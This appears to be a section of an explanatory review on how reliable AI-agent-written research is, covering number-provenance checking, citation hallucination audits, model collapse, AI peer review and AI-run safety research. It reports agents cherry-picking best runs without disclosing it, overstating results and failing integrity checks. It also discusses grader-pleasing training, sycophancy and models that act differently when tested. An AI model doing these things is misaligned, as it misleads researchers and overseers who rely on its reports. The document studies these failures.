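A more direct remedy is to have the agent record where each number comes from as it writes. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, describe a tool that does this. For every number, the agent writes a recipe, which is a few lines of code that calculate the value from the raw data. The tool runs the recipe after each edit. If the recipe returns $r$ and the agent has printed $v$ with $d$ decimal places, the number passes when

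$$|r - v| \le \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-d}$$

A printed accuracy of 84.8% fails the check if the recipe gives 81.8421, because the two differ by about 3 percentage points and rounding allows only 0.05. The recipe must read original data files and can't contain the printed value, so the agent can't pass by copying its answer into the recipe.

Nguyen and Bagci tested the tool by planting 138 errors in 24 papers. Most of the errors made the paper's own method look better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised each paper in response to an AI review. Without the tool, an average of 3.1 errors per paper remained. When using the tool was optional, 3.0 remained, and when it ran automatically after every edit, none remained. In another version, the "lead author" told the agent in a note not to weaken the headline results, and the agent still corrected every flattering error that the automatic check flagged.

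Agents make fewer such mistakes when they write up someone else's finished study. Nguyen and Bagci had agents revise papers based on ten existing research projects with public data, and about 4% of the numbers the agents added were wrong. In *Into the Unknown*, where agents had to plan, run and record the experiments themselves, 23% to 31% of the numbers lacked the right source. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and definitions of an error, but it suggests that many of the mistakes come from difficulty keeping track of a long project.

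The tool can't check whether a recipe calculates what the sentence describes. In one case, the recipe correctly counted 14 data series, but two were variants of others and the sentence referred only to the 12 distinct ones. People who recomputed 122 of the numbers by hand found 16 errors, and the tool had caught all but two. In both of the errors it missed, the recipe had calculated a slightly different quantity from the one in the text.

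### What correct numbers leave open

An agent can also mislead readers with numbers that recomputation would confirm. In Owen and Bye's test, which asked agents to invent a training method, some did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their records show that they knew what they were doing. If a method brings no improvement and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 runs will still beat the average by about 1.9 points. Recomputing the best score would confirm it, because one of the runs did produce it.

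Other AI-written papers overstate what a correct result shows. *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a writing system of 30 specialised agents that check each other's work. Two people audited two of the system's papers and three by a single agent. They found one wrong number among 618, but also five sentences that claimed more than the study had tested. For example, one paper said that label noise harms "linear classifiers", although the study had tested only one kind. On the tasks both systems attempted, each averaged 1.5 errors per paper, even though the team of agents produced about ninety times as much text. Five papers are too few to rank the systems, and the researchers were testing their own product.

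Recomputation helps even less when the experiment was a poor choice. In another ScientistCrew paper, on image segmentation, recomputation reproduced all 926 tagged numbers, yet AI reviewers gave the paper 3.25 out of 10. The paper openly reported that its new method had brought no statistically reliable improvement.

The two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues are the clearest example of honest but poor research. One project was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is receiving unfamiliar kinds of data. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a stronger case. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them, and wrote a script to reproduce every result.

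The agents were much worse at choosing experiments. The agent on the personas project had planned 42 hours of exploration, but it settled on a method after five and used little more than a third of its model-use budget. The agent on the other project tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original researchers, called that conclusion "a huge leap". The agent's own AI review had raised nearly the same objection, that six failed statistics don't rule out an advantage, but the agent kept the conclusion. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, wrote that its results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices".

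Those agents ran Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models have done better at related work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its staff's regular tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades their work as it would grade a person's. In October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

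In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings. These are one organisation's tasks and standards, and work that averages 82% can still be very useful to someone who corrects its faults. But the faults resemble those in the case studies, even though the newest models are much stronger.

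### Where the failures come from

A poor understanding of the science explains little of the misreporting. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol met similar shares of the research conditions, 71% and 75%, but very different shares of the integrity conditions, 67% and 89%. An agent can copy a fidelity from the right line of a file without understanding quantum physics, but it does need to keep track of its runs, which might be called having a world model of its own project. The agents in the PaperAnchor experiment corrected every planted error once the tool ran automatically, so for errors like these, a reliable external record can largely make up for weak tracking. Gaps in scientific knowledge probably matter more for the 83 papers that missed the scientists' research targets, though the benchmark can't separate these gaps from poor planning.

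Training that rewards a finished-looking paper is a plausible cause of some of the rest. If developers used AI reviewers' scores as the reward, training would do little to make agents report accurately. Nguyen and Bagci changed five numbers in each of 60 real papers so that they contradicted the rest of the text. More than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, yet the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For two of the three reviewing models, that drop is smaller than the usual difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper. The AI reviewer built for The AI Scientist also accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected.

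However, no one has yet varied such a reward and measured how the agents' papers change, and there is some evidence against this explanation. An agent trained mainly to make papers look finished should at least get the format right, but both papers in the case studies exceeded the page limit, and one had no figures in its main text.

Kirgis and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.8's work honest, but the model failed the integrity check on all 15 of its *Into the Unknown* papers. The two studies used different standards. Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresentation that served a stronger conclusion, while the judge in *Into the Unknown* counted any mismatch with the record. Together, the results suggest that carelessness causes more of the false statements than attempts to impress do. Developers can evidently reduce it, since the share of integrity conditions met rose by 31 percentage points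 between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, while the share of research conditions met rose by 13. The benchmark doesn't show whether the improvement came from training or from the software around the model.

Weak judgement accounts for most of the rejections in the case studies, where the agents did all the engineering and reported their failures openly. Agents also showed weak judgement in runs where they knew something was wrong. In one *Into the Unknown* run, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method had missed a required target and done worse than the baseline on all three new materials, but it wrote the paper anyway instead of trying another approach. More self-review may not fix this, because the models in Epoch's November test preferred their own output to better work by people.

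## What follows when unreliable output is trusted

Some of the errors described so far have reached the published literature. Invented references are the easiest to count, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't, and two large audits tried to count them in 2026.

### Counting papers that don't exist

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They looked up each title in two large databases, used a language model to set aside websites and other non-academic sources, and tried Google Scholar for the rest. Such searches always miss some real references, often because of garbled titles or obscure journals, so the researchers measured how common unmatched titles were before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and counted only the increase since then as hallucinated.

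| Archive | Main subjects | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social science, law | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine, life sciences | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Their total of 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025 assumes that the trends up to August continued until the end of the year.

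The other audit is *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet* in which Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) covered 2.5 million medical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. They checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, the number that the main index of medical research gives each paper. They classed a reference as fabricated if its identifier led to a different paper and its title appeared in none of four databases. They found 4,046 fabrications in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. A manual check of 500 entries put the system's precision at 91%, so about 360 of the fabrications may be false alarms. The check didn't measure how many fabrications the system missed.

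The two audits' results differ more than they first appear to. The PubMed Central papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 papers in late 2025, about 1/27 as many. Much of the gap probably arises because an invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the *Lancet* audit could catch only fakes that had picked up another paper's identifier. Zhao and colleagues consider their figure a lower bound, but their method would also count any other rise in hard-to-find references as hallucination.

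Fake references can also come from paper mills, which sell authorship of ready-made papers, and some are older than chatbots. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, found one in papers dated 2019 and 2021. The timing still points to AI, since both audits found the steepest rise from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues also found more hallucinated references in the arXiv subfields where authors seemed to use language models more (a correlation of 0.44). Most of the growth came from papers with only a few unmatched references, which looks more like authors failing to check an AI's suggestions than like wholesale fraud. But paper mills can use AI too, so the causes overlap.

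Publishers had acted on only 1.6% of the papers in the *Lancet* audit, or about 45, partly because many of the papers were new. But publishers can also be slow to correct problems they know about. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) describes a citation of a nonexistent article attributed to the site's co-founder. The citation was still in place a year after publication.

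Two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, want publishers to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. But according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Topaz prefers a correction when the reference is incidental, and 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fakes. A claim can be true even if the reference cited for it is fake. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased AI-generated citations of real papers are a bigger problem, and neither audit counted those.

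### From a review article to a guideline

Doctors usually rely on treatment guidelines rather than reading every study. The guidelines draw on systematic reviews, which draw on earlier review articles. Topaz described this chain to *National Business Daily*, a Chinese newspaper, and said that fabrication was 57% more common in review articles than in other papers, at 16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000. These figures fit the audit's totals only if they count affected papers, not fake references. Reviews have longer reference lists, so the difference doesn't show that their authors check less carefully.

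In the worst paper the audit describes, 18 of 30 references were fake. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* reports that some of the fabricated citations have already reached systematic reviews that inform clinical care. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an older case involving nearly 2,000 papers linked to the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, an authorship-for-sale scheme that began to appear in papers in 2019. Guidelines, patents and policy documents frequently cite these unreliable papers. Neither citation audit measured how often a fake reference changed a patient's treatment.

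Search engines can make a fake reference look more real. When a paper cites a work that Google Scholar can't find, the site may create an entry for it anyway, which another author can then find and cite. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. In their own audit, they counted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so they would have missed the fakes that had spread most widely.

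### Training on model-written text

Developers train new models on the same open archives, so one generation's errors could pass to the next. The best-known warning is a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on text written by its predecessor, then repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and the output later degenerated. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits in various colours.

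A simpler example shows why this happens. Suppose that each generation estimates an average from $T$ examples with variance $\sigma^2$, then produces the only examples the next generation sees. Each generation adds a new sampling error, so after $n$ generations the variance of the estimate is $n\sigma^2/T$. If developers instead add each new batch to all the earlier data, the error in batch $n$ moves the estimate by only $1/n$ as much, and the variance is

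$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

After 100 generations, the variance has grown a hundredfold in the first case and by less than two-thirds in the second. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues proved a similar bound for linear regression in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), and found that small language models also avoided collapse when the original data stayed in the training set. Since developers have no reason to throw away older text, a full collapse seems unlikely.

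Keeping the old data doesn't remove false statements from the new data, though. For references, the effect of imitation should be small, since a perfect predictor of the 2025 papers in PubMed Central would invent about 0.3% of its references by imitation alone. The newest models almost never invent references, according to a Stanford study that Губайловский describes in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"). Any feedback from earlier fakes has therefore been too weak to stop the improvement. A false claim that many papers repeat is more worrying, because repetition helps a model learn it just as it does a true one.

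### Cheap to write, expensive to check

A careful referee needs hours to read a paper that an AI may have drafted in minutes. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the AAAI, a major AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people. Some referees now have AI write their reviews. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI text, that 21% of the 75,800 reviews at the ICLR 2026 conference were written entirely by AI.

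AI reviewers can miss serious flaws. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, gave four models 200 articles from journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*. The models recommended rejection or major revision in 76% of the reviews, but the rate ranged from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another. A model that objects to every paper doesn't help an editor choose between them. When Hamroun planted one serious flaw in each paper, the models detected between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), AI reviewers also missed errors and described figures they hadn't received.

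King and Worthington (2026) reach a much more favourable conclusion in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. By every measure they tried, AI reviews were better than those of well-paid human experts whose work editors and authors had rated unusually highly. The results are compatible, because an AI reviewer can miss half of all planted flaws and still do better than a human reviewer. King and Worthington list failure to detect major errors among the known faults of human review.

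Detection also depends on the type of error. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested models on ten psychology papers with planted errors. The models caught the first set so easily that it was useless as a test, and to make the errors harder to catch, the researchers had to delete important information as well as insert mistakes. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues built a reviewer that looks up cited papers, checks equations with algebra software and runs code to test numerical claims. It was better than the other systems at finding citation errors in astrophysics, but in machine learning it did no better than the best single model.

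Authors can use the same tools before they submit. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, reports in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that 5.95% of 656 mathematics papers posted before August 2026 had a major error, compared with 1.46% of 137 papers from August and September. At the earlier rate, about eight of the newer papers would have had major errors, but only two did, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Many of Gehrunger's colleagues now run drafts through an AI model first. But if he found the errors with a similar model, the drop may only mean that authors are fixing the errors such models can find.

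Journals and preprint servers have begun to respond. In an interview with 林 (2026), *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, said that its journals reject papers with inappropriate hallucinated citations even after initially accepting them. The journals also screen references automatically, although the tools miss some realistic fakes. Taylor & Francis returns manuscripts with suspect references to their authors and usually rejects those with more than a few. arXiv moderators reject a disproportionate share of manuscripts with hallucinated references, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of these references still get through. In a sample of biology preprints, 85% of the hallucinated references remained in the published journal version. Looking up a title is one of the easiest checks in science, which suggests that errors that are harder to detect get through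 too.

### When AI does the safety research

AI companies also need research on whether their models are safe to release, for example on whether a model would deceive its users or resist correction. If AI agents do this research, a convincing but wrong result could lead a company to release a dangerous model, even if the agents intended no harm. In the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, one agent concluded too much from a few failed attempts. An agent that did the same after a few tests failed to find deception could declare a deceptive model honest.

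Such a mistake is hard to catch because the field has few easy checks. No proof checker can certify that a model is honest, and nobody can stage a real catastrophe to see how the model behaves. Rare failures also take many tests to rule out. If a model fails in a fraction $p$ of situations, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million situations, researchers would need about three million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and a model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave differently in the test. Joe Carlsmith adds in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that conceptual work, such as arguing about how future systems might behave, is harder to evaluate than experiments.

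The usual reply is that a single wrong paper rarely decides anything. Other groups try to reproduce important results, companies test products on a few users first, and hospitals and regulators adopt new technology slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this caution limits how fast AI can spread in settings where mistakes are dangerous. They give the example of a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it.

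The outside check worked, but hospitals were already using the tool by then. Validation after release is a reasonable safeguard when failures are frequent, visible and limited to one place. Most errors in safety research may well be like this, such as a filter that blocks too few harmful requests. Validation after release is a much weaker safeguard against failures that are rare or that appear only when a model has more power than it had in testing. Adoption can also be fast, because a company can switch millions of users to a new model in a day.

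### Honest mistakes and answers shaped for a grader

Which safeguards work depends on where the errors come from. A model that lacks a fact or loses track of its files makes mistakes regardless of who will check them, but one trained to satisfy a grader may learn to make the mistakes that the grader overlooks or rewards. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model praised almost any idea a user proposed. According to Губайловский, the company admitted it had relied too heavily on users' immediate ratings in training. The Stanford researchers gave 20 models the prompts from earlier papers on 50 known quirks. They found that nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared in newer models, but the tendency to agree with the user had grown.

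Extra checks work well against honest mistakes. If three reviewers each catch 60% of flaws independently, 0.4³, or 6.4%, get past all of them. Real reviewers miss some of the same flaws, but *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found surprisingly little overlap in the errors that different models catch, so combining several models helps. Complete logs and automatic recalculation also help, as they did with misreported experiments.

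If developers have trained a model against an automated reviewer, the remaining flaws are largely ones that reviewer misses, so running it three times adds little. Developers need at least one check that they never use in training, such as an expert who examines a random sample of results in depth. If they start training on that check's findings, they need a new one. They may also have to change the reward itself.

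A single wrong answer seldom shows what caused it, but a collection of errors can. Careless mistakes should favour a paper's conclusion about half the time. If 18 of 20 errors favour it, carelessness alone is an unlikely cause, since 20 coin tosses give at least 18 heads only about once in 5,000 attempts. The test isn't conclusive, because honest researchers also recheck disappointing numbers more often than welcome ones. In safety research, honest mistakes would sometimes delay a safe model and sometimes lead to the release of a dangerous one. If the grader prefers to hear that a model is safe, the errors will mostly favour release.
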